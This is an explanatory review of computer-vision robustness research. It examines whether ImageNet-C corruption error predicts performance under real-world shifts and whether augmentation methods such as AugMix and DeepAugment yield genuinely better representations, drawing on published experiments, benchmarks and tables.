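A plain ResNet-50 misclassified 27.2% of shop fronts like those it had trained on and 56.7% of those in France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4%, while the other augmentation methods raised it by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Photographs from the older camera or earlier years added only 1.4 points at most to the plain network's error. French shops have different buildings and signs, and training on distorted images doesn't teach a network to recognize them.

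On the clothing images, Hendrycks and colleagues scored networks by mean average precision, where higher is better. The plain ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on familiar images and an average of 55.1 on the shifted sets. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, slightly widening the gap. No method improved on the shifted sets by more than its improvement on familiar images would explain.

The networks in the shop-front and clothing tests were trained on shop-front and clothing images and have no ImageNet-C scores. The tests therefore don't directly compare networks with high and low mCE, but they show that methods known to lower mCE don't help with every kind of shift. The shop-front test covered only data augmentation, because each version of the data could be kept for only 30 days.

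Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on ImageNet-R and real blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. That is too strong for photographs of shop fronts and clothes, and they conclude more carefully that no method helped on every shift and that researchers should use several tests. They also overstate Taori and colleagues' claim, which was that robustness techniques often help little or not at all on natural shifts, not that they cannot help.

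### ImageNet-R in the larger testbed

In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their testbed and confirmed the main result. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, close to the raw gain of 10.7 points that Hendrycks and colleagues had reported.

Across all the networks with a robustness technique or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-R (0.35). The correlation rose to 0.76 among networks that used neither adversarial training nor extra data. Within that group, which includes AugMix and DeepAugment, corruption robustness is a good guide to performance on renditions.

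The other two groups weaken the overall relationship because they reach high scores on ImageNet-R in other ways. One adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points above the line, more than twice the margin for DeepAugment with AugMix. Some networks trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points above it, but others gained nothing.

DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. On the video frames, it did about as well as training on several corruptions at once. The two research groups therefore agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about which natural test sets should count. The sets Taori and colleagues first chose included none with strong blur or unusual texture.

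### Choosing the corruptions

A different selection of corruptions might predict performance on real images better than ImageNet-C's 15. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, started with 40 candidate corruptions and looked for those that test the same ability. For each pair, they measured how far training on one corruption helps with the other:

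$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{s}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{s}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

*R* is a network's accuracy under a corruption divided by its clean accuracy. Network *m*₁ was trained on corruption *c*₁, *m*₂ on *c*₂, and *s* only on clean images. The first fraction is the gain in robustness to *c*₂ from training on *c*₁, divided by the gain from training on *c*₂. The second fraction swaps the two corruptions. A score of 0 means no shared benefit, and 1 means the corruptions are interchangeable.

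Laugros and colleagues then grouped the corruptions by their scores into six clusters. Five have a clear theme: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained damage such as noise, and colour changes. The sixth is mixed. To check the clusters, they tested 21 networks on every corruption. The drops in accuracy had an average correlation of 0.67 between corruptions in the same cluster and 0.10 between corruptions in different clusters.

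Next they built thousands of random benchmarks and compared each with five natural test sets. Benchmarks predicted the natural results better when they drew on more clusters, gave each cluster equal weight and contained more corruptions. The best had three corruptions from each of the six clusters. The table gives the correlation between the drop in accuracy on each synthetic benchmark and the drop on each natural set.

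| Natural test set | ImageNet-C | Balanced selection |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| ObjectNet | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| **Average** | **0.70** | **0.75** |

The improvement from 0.70 to 0.75 is modest, and with 21 networks, a measured correlation of 0.70 could reflect a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9. The balanced selection also did worse than ImageNet-C on ImageNetV2, which Laugros and colleagues could not explain.

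### Why the correlations differ so much

Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between robustness to ImageNet-C and robustness to ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues report 0.24 for corruptions in general. The two studies differ mainly in what they correlated. Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop, which is clean accuracy minus accuracy on the shifted images, because companies usually measure robustness that way. They note that the raw drop is fair only for comparing networks of similar clean accuracy, and write that theirs meet this condition.

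The networks compared seem to differ widely in clean accuracy. They include a ResNet-18, which has 69.8% clean accuracy in Taori and colleagues' testbed, and a ResNet-50 trained against adversarial changes, whose closest match in the testbed has 62.4%. They also include an Instagram-trained ResNeXt-101, a smaller version of which reaches 82.2%. Because more accurate networks lose less accuracy on both tests, differences in clean accuracy alone can produce a high correlation between the two drops.

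This effect can be large. Consider the six networks whose ImageNetV2 scores appear earlier, which are PNASNet, NASNet, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, VGG-19 and AlexNet. If each had exactly the corruption accuracy that the testbed's line predicts from its clean accuracy, none would have any effective robustness to corruption. AlexNet would then lose 38.0 points under corruption and PNASNet 23.6, while their measured losses on ImageNetV2 are 12.5 and 10.7. Over all six networks, the correlation between the drops would be 0.95. Clean accuracy could therefore account for all of Laugros and colleagues' 0.86.

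The pattern across test sets supports this explanation. Laugros and colleagues' correlations for ImageNet-C are highest on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, where clean accuracy is an excellent predictor and Taori and colleagues found almost no link. On ImageNet-R, where clean accuracy explains less, the two results are much closer, at 0.57 for raw drops and 0.35 for effective robustness. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in the networks and corruptions used.

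Taori and colleagues describe the same problem in earlier work by Gu and others, who found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy under colour changes and robustness on video. After accounting for clean accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5, though their video sets were also more carefully cleaned.

The advantage of a balanced selection may be more than a side effect of clean accuracy, because it appears on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but disappears on the two sets that clean accuracy predicts best. Confirming this would require repeating the comparison with effective robustness.

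### Real weather on the road

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real weather directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. They tested models trained on ordinary street scenes on similar scenes altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on photographs of real night, fog, rain and snow.

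The average score over the 15 corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on the real photographs. Results for single conditions varied widely.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Simulated snow predicted results in real snow well, even though the two look quite different to a person. Simulated frost, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted results in real fog better than simulated fog did. A corruption's name is therefore not a reliable indication of the real condition it represents. The weak result for brightness is less surprising, since the ImageNet-C brightness corruption makes images lighter and night makes them darker.

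Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for collecting real photographs. But they compared raw scores, and a model that is better at segmentation in general will score higher on both tests. The 0.76 therefore has the same weakness as Laugros and colleagues' figures. The low correlations for fog and night are more informative, because differences in general skill would normally raise them too.

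### Real cameras

ImageNet-C changes an image after the camera has recorded it, while poor light and bad camera settings destroy information earlier. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) created this earlier kind of damage physically in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the lights on and off, at many settings of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images.

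The results for DeepAugment with AugMix seem contradictory at first. Briefly retraining a ResNet-50 with the two methods raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 57.4% but slightly lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES, from 49.6% to 49.1%. Yet the ready-made network from Hendrycks and colleagues, trained with the same methods, beat a plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES. It scored 53.3% against 32.2% with automatic exposure, and 61.4% against 50.2% over all the manual settings.

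The brief retraining used only about 1,000 original images, five per class, so the ready-made network is the better test of the methods. However, Baek and colleagues list that network as pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This may be a mistake, because Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with ImageNet-21k pretraining as a separate method. If the listing is correct, the extra data could explain some of the advantage.

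Adding real camera images to the retraining data raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%, a larger gain than any of the digital methods achieved. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.8 points. The two benchmarks therefore seem to measure partly different abilities.

A follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which uses printed photographs instead of a screen and more varied lighting. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (November 2026), Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues showed how much the results depend on the way the images are printed and photographed. They reprinted 20 of the images at two sizes and photographed each print at two zoom settings under five levels of light. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 models was 28% on the original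 benchmark's versions of these 20 images, 54% on small prints without zoom, and 88% on large prints with zoom.

Yuan and colleagues studied camera control, but their detailed results are also relevant to corruption error. The table compares three of their networks using automatic exposure. Of the three, ResNet-152 has the lowest clean error, and ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix has the lowest mCE.

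| Images | Plain ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix (%) | ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 11.7 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| Small print | 20.0 | 64.3 | 33.7 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 30.0 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| Large print | 70.0 | 71.0 | 86.3 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 71.3 | 71.7 | 84.7 |

On small prints, which lose much of their fine detail, the network with the lower mCE does far better. On large prints, the network with the lower clean error leads by 13 to 15 points, and DeepAugment with AugMix does barely better than a plain ResNet-50. The lighting was the same in the four new versions, so print size must explain the difference. Corruption error seems to be the better guide for images that have lost detail, and clean error for images that have not. This is tentative because there were only 20 source images, but it fits the results on real blur and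 ImageNetV2.

The same group also photographed four real objects under three kinds of lighting. The plain ResNet-50 got six of the twelve combinations of object and lighting right (50%), and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix got eight (67%).

### Shifts without a good test

Blur is the only one of ImageNet-C's four corruption groups that these studies test directly on real photographs of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-ES includes real sensor noise, but mixed with changes in exposure. The evidence on real weather comes from segmentation of road scenes. The evidence on JPEG compression and pixelation is only indirect, from video frames and small prints. Methods that lower corruption error have brought little or no benefit where the content of the picture changes, as with foreign shop fronts or partly hidden clothes.

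The test set in *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) could fill some of these gaps. It contains 8,900 photographs by blind people who wanted to know what was in their pictures, labelled for testing ImageNet models. Comparisons between fields are also difficult. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes research on simulated corruptions, perceived image quality and real camera faults as largely separate, with different ways of defining and grading damage.

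Medical studies still mostly simulate image damage. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces MediMeta-C, a medical counterpart to ImageNet-C with seven simulated corruptions at five severities. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* also altered existing images, in this case wrist X-rays, and cautions that these may not capture the motion blur and partly hidden bones seen in clinical practice. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction*, a review of methods that repair damaged scans, found that image quality after repair was generally lower on real scans than on simulated ones, though it had few studies to compare.

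Artificial overexposure made a plant disease classifier look much more fragile than it was. *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making* tests the classifier, which was trained on ordinary photographs, on three data sets. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) was between 0.47 and 0.61 on artificially overexposed photographs, but between 0.95 and 0.98 on photographs actually taken in too much light. But the high scores on real photographs are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because two of the data sets are very easy. A network trained and tested on copies too blurred for a person to see the disease still scored 0.94 and 0.98 on them.

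## Does a lower corruption error mean better representations?

Two ResNet-50s with almost the same clean error can perform very differently on ImageNet-C. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with standard training, and 24.2% and 53.6 for one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. The 23-point gap in mCE, which clean error does not reflect, is about as large as the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

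Neither network trained on any of the 15 test corruptions, so by Hendrycks and Dietterich's reasoning the second must have learned better features. But its training images were heavily distorted, and some of those distortions may resemble the test corruptions. If so, the network may score well because it trained on similar damage. Telling the two explanations apart requires testing the same networks on damage that resembles neither the training distortions nor the test corruptions.

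### What the methods do to training images

AugMix uses simple operations such as rotating or shifting an image, or reducing its number of colour levels. For each photograph *x* it builds three chains of one to three random operations, applies each chain to a copy, and blends the results with the original:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

The weights *w* are random and add up to 1, and *m* is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending adds a lot of variety without taking the picture too far from the original. During training, the method also adds a penalty that grows as the network's predictions for a photograph and two AugMix versions of it diverge.

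In *AugMix*, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 this way, and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. They left out every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of contrast, colour and brightness and all noise and blur. Most of the benefit came from the blended images, which alone cut a network's error on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10 from 26.9% to 13.1%. Adding the penalty lowered it to 11.2%.

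DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network, for example one with some weights set to zero or reversed in sign. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to increase their resolution. Images from the compression network lowered mCE from 76.7 to 67.0, those from the resolution network to 64.0, and both sets together to 60.4. The resolution network's images cut the corruption error on pixelation from 77 to 46, which may be a case of hidden overlap, since a pixelated image is a low-resolution image. But the compression network's images left the error on JPEG compression about the same (78 against 77), so training on images from a related process doesn't always help.

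Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to one randomly placed square of the image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a compromise between adding noise to the whole image, which made networks more robust to noise but less accurate, and blanking out a square, which made them more accurate but no more robust. With Patch Gaussian, a ResNet-50's mCE fell from 75.3 to 71.4, and its clean accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

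Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so Patch Gaussian breaks the benchmark's rule. To see how much this mattered, Lopes and colleagues also scored the network without the noise types. With the corruptions applied in memory, its mCE was 12.8% below the plain network's across all types, but only 3.1% below when noise was excluded.

Geirhos and others created Stylized ImageNet in 2019 by repainting the training photographs in the style of artworks, which replaces the natural textures but keeps the outlines of objects. When Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both the original and the repainted images, its mCE fell from 80.6 to 73.3 and its clean error rose from 23.9% to 27.2%.

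### Resemblance between training and test images

Training images can contain blur even when blur is not one of the training operations. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one type of alteration each and tested them on motion blur, which was not one of those alterations. Geometric alterations such as shifting the image helped a great deal, while colour changes did not help at all. The networks trained on several altered copies of an image laid over one another, and overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur.

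To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues first gave every alteration *t* a position in a feature space. They took a network trained without special augmentation and recorded how much *t* changes its last layer of features $\hat f$, on average, over a fixed sample of images $\mathbb{D}_S$:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathbb{D}_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

They then defined the minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption:

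$$d(A,C)=\min_{a\in A}\left\lVert f(a)-\bar f_C\right\rVert,\qquad \bar f_C=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}f(c)$$

Here $A$ is a random sample of 100,000 alterations that the method produces, and $C$ is a sample of 100 versions of the corruption, whose average position is $\bar f_C$. The distance is measured from $\bar f_C$ to the closest alteration in $A$.

Mintun and colleagues measured the distance from a corruption to the closest training augmentation, because a network needs very few relevant examples to learn to handle a corruption. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption predicts error poorly because it grows steadily as the share of impulse noise falls.

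They tested the measure on 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations, of which five were geometric and four changed colours. They trained a network with each scheme and compared its error on each of the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C with the scheme's distance from that corruption. Schemes closer to a corruption generally gave lower error on it. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, including 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur, but it was weak for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35).

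If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that don't resemble the old ones. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were farthest from ImageNet-C's in the feature space. They set the severities so that a plain ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method did. The result is ImageNet-C-bar. Its corruptions are:

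- blue, brown, plasma and Perlin noise, which are random patterns of different coarseness
- single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves
- a checkerboard of blanked-out squares
- sparkles and inverse sparkles
- caustic refraction, a distortion like that seen through rippling water

The table gives ordinary error rates in percent, averaged over the corruptions. All the networks are ResNet-50s. AutoAugment alters training images in ways that a search program chose to improve clean accuracy, and adversarial noise training uses noise that a second model learns to make as confusing as possible. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show how many points each method improves on the plain network.

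| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
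| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every augmentation method did worse on the new corruptions, while the plain network did slightly better. Patch Gaussian and AugMix did equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian lost seven-eighths of its gain and AugMix lost two-fifths. Corruption error on ImageNet-C therefore cannot show whether a network has become more robust in general or has mostly learned to handle noise.

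Networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss. Mintun and colleagues tested five. Error rose by 1.1 points for a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images and by 0.1 for an EfficientNet trained with extra unlabelled images. It fell by 2.3 points for an ordinary EfficientNet, 2.8 for a modified ResNet called ResNeSt, and 3.4 for a small Transformer. (The Transformer's training recipe does include strong augmentation, so the group is not a pure contrast.)

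The ranking of models also changes on the new corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix has a lower error than ResNeSt on ImageNet-C (41.0% against 44.4%) but a higher error on the new corruptions (48.3% against 41.6%).

In these results, DeepAugment with AugMix still gains 9.4 points on corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C's, which is hard to attribute to training on images like those in the test. A fair objection to the new corruptions is that photographs rarely contain sine waves or checkerboards, and someone choosing a network for a cheap camera has good reason to care more about noise and blur. But the claim is that the representations are better in general, and a general improvement should also show up on unfamiliar corruptions.

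Resemblance might also explain why Taori and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed about natural photographs. Mintun and colleagues suggest that a gain on synthetic corruptions will carry over to real images with similar-looking damage, but probably not to others. The two groups that disagreed used different corruptions and different photographs, so their photographs may have resembled their corruptions to different degrees. This fits the results on real blur, where gains carried over, and on French shop fronts, where they didn't. It is still a conjecture, because Mintun and colleagues did not measure distances to any real photographs.

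### Training on noise

The earliest evidence that networks learn particular kinds of damage came from experiments with noise. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted images sorted into 16 broad categories. Networks trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, although the two look fairly similar to a person. A single network could learn all eight distortions it was trained on, but it classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly on a noise type left out of training, where guessing gives about 6%.

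Hendrycks and Dietterich found similar problems with two existing remedies. Stability training, which teaches a network to give the same answer for a clean and a noisy copy of an image, didn't help even on other types of noise. Removing noise from images before classification hurt performance on other corruptions.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found that properly tuned training with Gaussian or speckle noise "generalizes surprisingly well to unseen corruptions". With a ResNet-50, it easily matched the best earlier ImageNet-C result. They also introduced adversarial noise training, which improved the score further.

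How well noise training generalises depends on which corruptions count as unseen. The figures below are averages of the corruption errors that Hendrycks and colleagues publish, calculated separately for the three noise types and the other twelve.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Average CE, noise types | Average CE, other types | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 81.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 51.0 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
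| Images in artistic styles | 67.0 | 69.9 | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 67.0 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 48.7 | 63.2 | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 45.0 | 55.8 | 53.6 |

Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor. It isn't one of the 15 test corruptions, but training on it lowers corruption error by 31 points on the benchmark's three noise types and by only 3 points on the other 12 corruptions. Nearly three-quarters of the fall in mCE therefore comes from a fifth of the benchmark. The total fall of 8.4 points is almost exactly what Hendrycks and Dietterich got by switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50. mCE alone doesn't show that the improvement from speckle noise is concentrated in three corruptions, while the improvement from ResNeXt-50 may be much broader.

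DeepAugment with AugMix, by contrast, lowers corruption error on all 15 types, by 5 points on brightness and by 12 to 39 points on each of the others.

### The frequency account

A more general explanation treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fine detail that varies from one pixel to the next. Random noise adds a lot of high-frequency content, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

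Yin, Lopes and colleagues (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019) used the frequency of corruptions to explain why robustness methods help on some and hurt on others. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both made networks more robust to high-frequency corruptions and less robust to low-frequency ones. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests shows the same pattern. Its corruption errors are 118 on fog and 111 on contrast, both worse than AlexNet's 100, but 72 on pixelation, which is better than the plain ResNet-50's 77.

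Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured networks' sensitivity to different frequencies by adding a single wave pattern to every CIFAR-10 test image, recording the error, and repeating this for each frequency. An ordinary network did well with low-frequency waves but misclassified more than 80% of images with high-frequency ones. A network trained with AugMix was much more robust to middle and high frequencies and no worse at low ones.

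The results on ImageNet-C-bar fit this account closely. Of its ten new corruptions, blue noise, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves have the most regular or fine-grained patterns, and these three account for 85% to 98% of the total gain from AugMix, DeepAugment and the two combined. On the other seven, DeepAugment with AugMix improves on the plain network by an average of 2 points. The pattern is stronger for adversarial noise training, which cuts error on blue noise from 68.6% to 35.8% but does worse than the plain network on six of those seven, by up to 7.5 points.

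Lower sensitivity to fine patterns is a real change in a network's features, so the frequency account gives the premise some support. But the improvement is narrow, and how much it lowers the score depends on how many high-frequency corruptions the benchmark includes. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. They also built a training penalty that changes this sensitivity, and it raised accuracy on robustness tests.

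### A lower error with the same weights

The strongest evidence against reading mCE as a measure of learned features involves no new training. ResNet-50 and many other convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature *z* using its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

$$\hat z=\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The network estimates *μ* and *σ* on clean images during training and then keeps them fixed. Noise or fog changes the typical values of the features, so the stored *μ* and *σ* no longer match them and the later layers receive badly scaled input.

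Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recomputed the batch normalization statistics on the corrupted images, which requires no labels. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to about 62, though every learned weight stayed the same. That is about level with the 62.2 of ResNeXt-101, the best network in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper.

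Hendrycks and Dietterich's argument depends on differences in mCE coming from differences in representation. Recomputing the statistics changes the features that reach the classifier but not what the network has learned to detect, so whether it changes the representation is partly a matter of definition. Much of ResNet-50's high corruption error therefore came from useful features at the wrong scale, which can't be distinguished from missing features with the standard test.

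Augmentation still helps after the correction. Schneider and colleagues also recomputed the statistics of the network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, and its mCE fell from 53.6 to 45.4. The gap between it and the plain ResNet-50 shrank from 23 points to about 17, so roughly three-quarters of the original advantage must come from something else. Mintun and colleagues found a compatible result on CIFAR-10 when they recomputed a plain network's statistics on augmented images without changing its weights. The network's error on a corruption still depended on how closely the augmentation resembled that corruption, but less strongly than after full training.

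Scores obtained by recomputing batch normalisation statistics on corrupted images don't belong in the same ranking as ordinary scores. The method needs a number of images with the same corruption to work well, so it suits a camera on a foggy road better than a website that receives a mixture of users' photographs. It also doesn't apply to networks without batch normalisation, including most Transformers.

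### Shape and texture

In 2019, Geirhos and others introduced Stylized ImageNet and argued that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. They also argued that making networks rely more on shape makes them more robust. If so, mCE would partly measure how closely a network's features resemble those of human vision.

Researchers measure shape bias with images that combine the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. They count how often a network names the shape or the texture, and shape bias is the share of those answers that name the shape. People average 0.96, and most networks score far lower, according to Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*

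Training on repainted images does improve corruption error, but there are two reasons to doubt that shape is responsible. First, the improvement is small in the most accurate version of the shape-biased network, which was trained on both repainted and ordinary images and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones. In Lopes and colleagues' comparison, its mCE was 73.8, against 75.3 for a plain ResNet-50. Second, only a third of the gain from Stylized ImageNet carries over to ImageNet-C-bar, although the new corruptions mostly leave the shapes of objects visible. Mintun and colleagues suspect that repainting mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions. Its largest gains on the new set, on blue noise (14 points) and single-frequency noise (10 points), are consistent with this.

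The texture explanation fits the results on paintings and other renditions better, since training on artistic styles lowered error there more than pretraining on ImageNet-21k did. It may be right for that kind of shift but not explain corruption robustness.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested the idea more broadly by correlating networks' generalisation with three supposed differences between human and machine vision. They measured shape bias, spectral bias (accuracy on images filtered to keep only some frequencies) and the critical band (the range of frequencies at which added noise disrupts recognition). None of these was enough to predict how well a model generalises overall. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) cites their result as evidence that several explanations based on such biases fail to explain robustness.

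### Guarding against overlap

Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruption types as data, using some to develop a method and dissimilar ones for the final test. Fifteen types is a tiny dataset by machine learning standards, and augmentation methods often combine only about ten basic operations. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra types for tuning, but these are too similar to the other 15 to reveal overfitting.

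Several later benchmarks allow a broader test. Wang and colleagues test models on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC. The corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC account for scene geometry. *Suppress and Diversify* uses the same three benchmarks and adds ImageNetV2-C, which applies the 15 original corruptions to the ImageNetV2 photographs. This addition guards against tuning to particular photographs, but not against tuning to particular corruptions.

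*Suppress and Diversify* keeps the half of the channels (individual feature detectors) in a network's first stage whose output changes least when an image is corrupted, and replaces the other half with shuffled and flipped copies of the stable channels. In a ResNet-50, this lowers mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C, 3.9 on ImageNetV2-C and 1.9 on ImageNet-3DCC, but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar.

mCE on ImageNet-C improved in all 28 combinations of architecture and training method that the paper reports on the full ImageNet. On ImageNet-C-bar, it improved in 16, stayed the same in 2 and got worse in 10. The headline figure averages the four benchmarks, which hides this difference.

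Part of the reason may be how the method chooses its channels. It measures stability on images with altered contrast and added noise, and ImageNet-C includes both. This can't be the whole explanation, because other image changes worked nearly as well. A ResNet-18 gained 2.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet-C with contrast and noise, and 1.9 points with added low-frequency patterns.

*Suppress and Diversify* also examines the features themselves, which tests the original claim more directly than any error rate does. It compares a network's features for clean and corrupted versions of the same images and finds them more alike at every depth after the method is applied. But features can be stable without being good, since a channel that always outputs zero is perfectly stable. With the strictest measures of stability, a ResNet-18 gained almost 4 points on ImageNet-C and lost almost 2 on clean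 images.

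## Does ImageNet-C still test models trained on web images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, and to declare it if they did. The rule was easy to follow with ImageNet, because researchers knew which alterations they had added to its 1.3 million photographs. Nobody can declare which corruptions appear in a billion images collected from the web. People often post blurred, grainy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so a web-scale training set almost certainly contains examples of most ImageNet-C corruptions. A model trained on it may score well because its training images had similar corruptions. Data augmentation raises the same doubt, but researchers can list the operations they used and compare them with the test corruptions.

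### Networks trained on Instagram images

In 2019, Facebook AI released some early networks of this kind, four ResNeXt-101s of different widths trained on about a billion Instagram images with unreliable labels and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compared them with a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet.

| Network | Training images | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
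|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 8 | ImageNet | 20.7 | 66.6 | 91.1 |
| Width 8 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 17.8 | 51.7 | 65.6 |
| Width 16 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 15.8 | 48.8 | 65.0 |
| Width 32 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 14.9 | 47.0 | 63.8 |
| Width 48 | Instagram, then ImageNet | 14.6 | 45.7 | 61.8 |

The two networks of width 8 have the same architecture, so the training data must explain the 14.9-point difference in mCE. Orhan pointed out that the gains on corrupted images "far outpace" the gains in clean accuracy, and suggested that ImageNet-C may therefore be the more meaningful test of future progress. Hendrycks and Dietterich had made the same claim, but they assumed that the networks had not been trained on the test corruptions, which is doubtful for networks trained on a billion Instagram images.

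Clean accuracy also explains more of the gain than the mCE figures suggest. The 14.9-point fall in mCE is roughly 12 points of unnormalized error. The line through Taori and colleagues' standard networks predicts about 6.5 of those points from the accompanying 2.9-point rise in clean accuracy. The other 5 or so could come from training on corrupted images or from better features, and the comparison can't separate the two.

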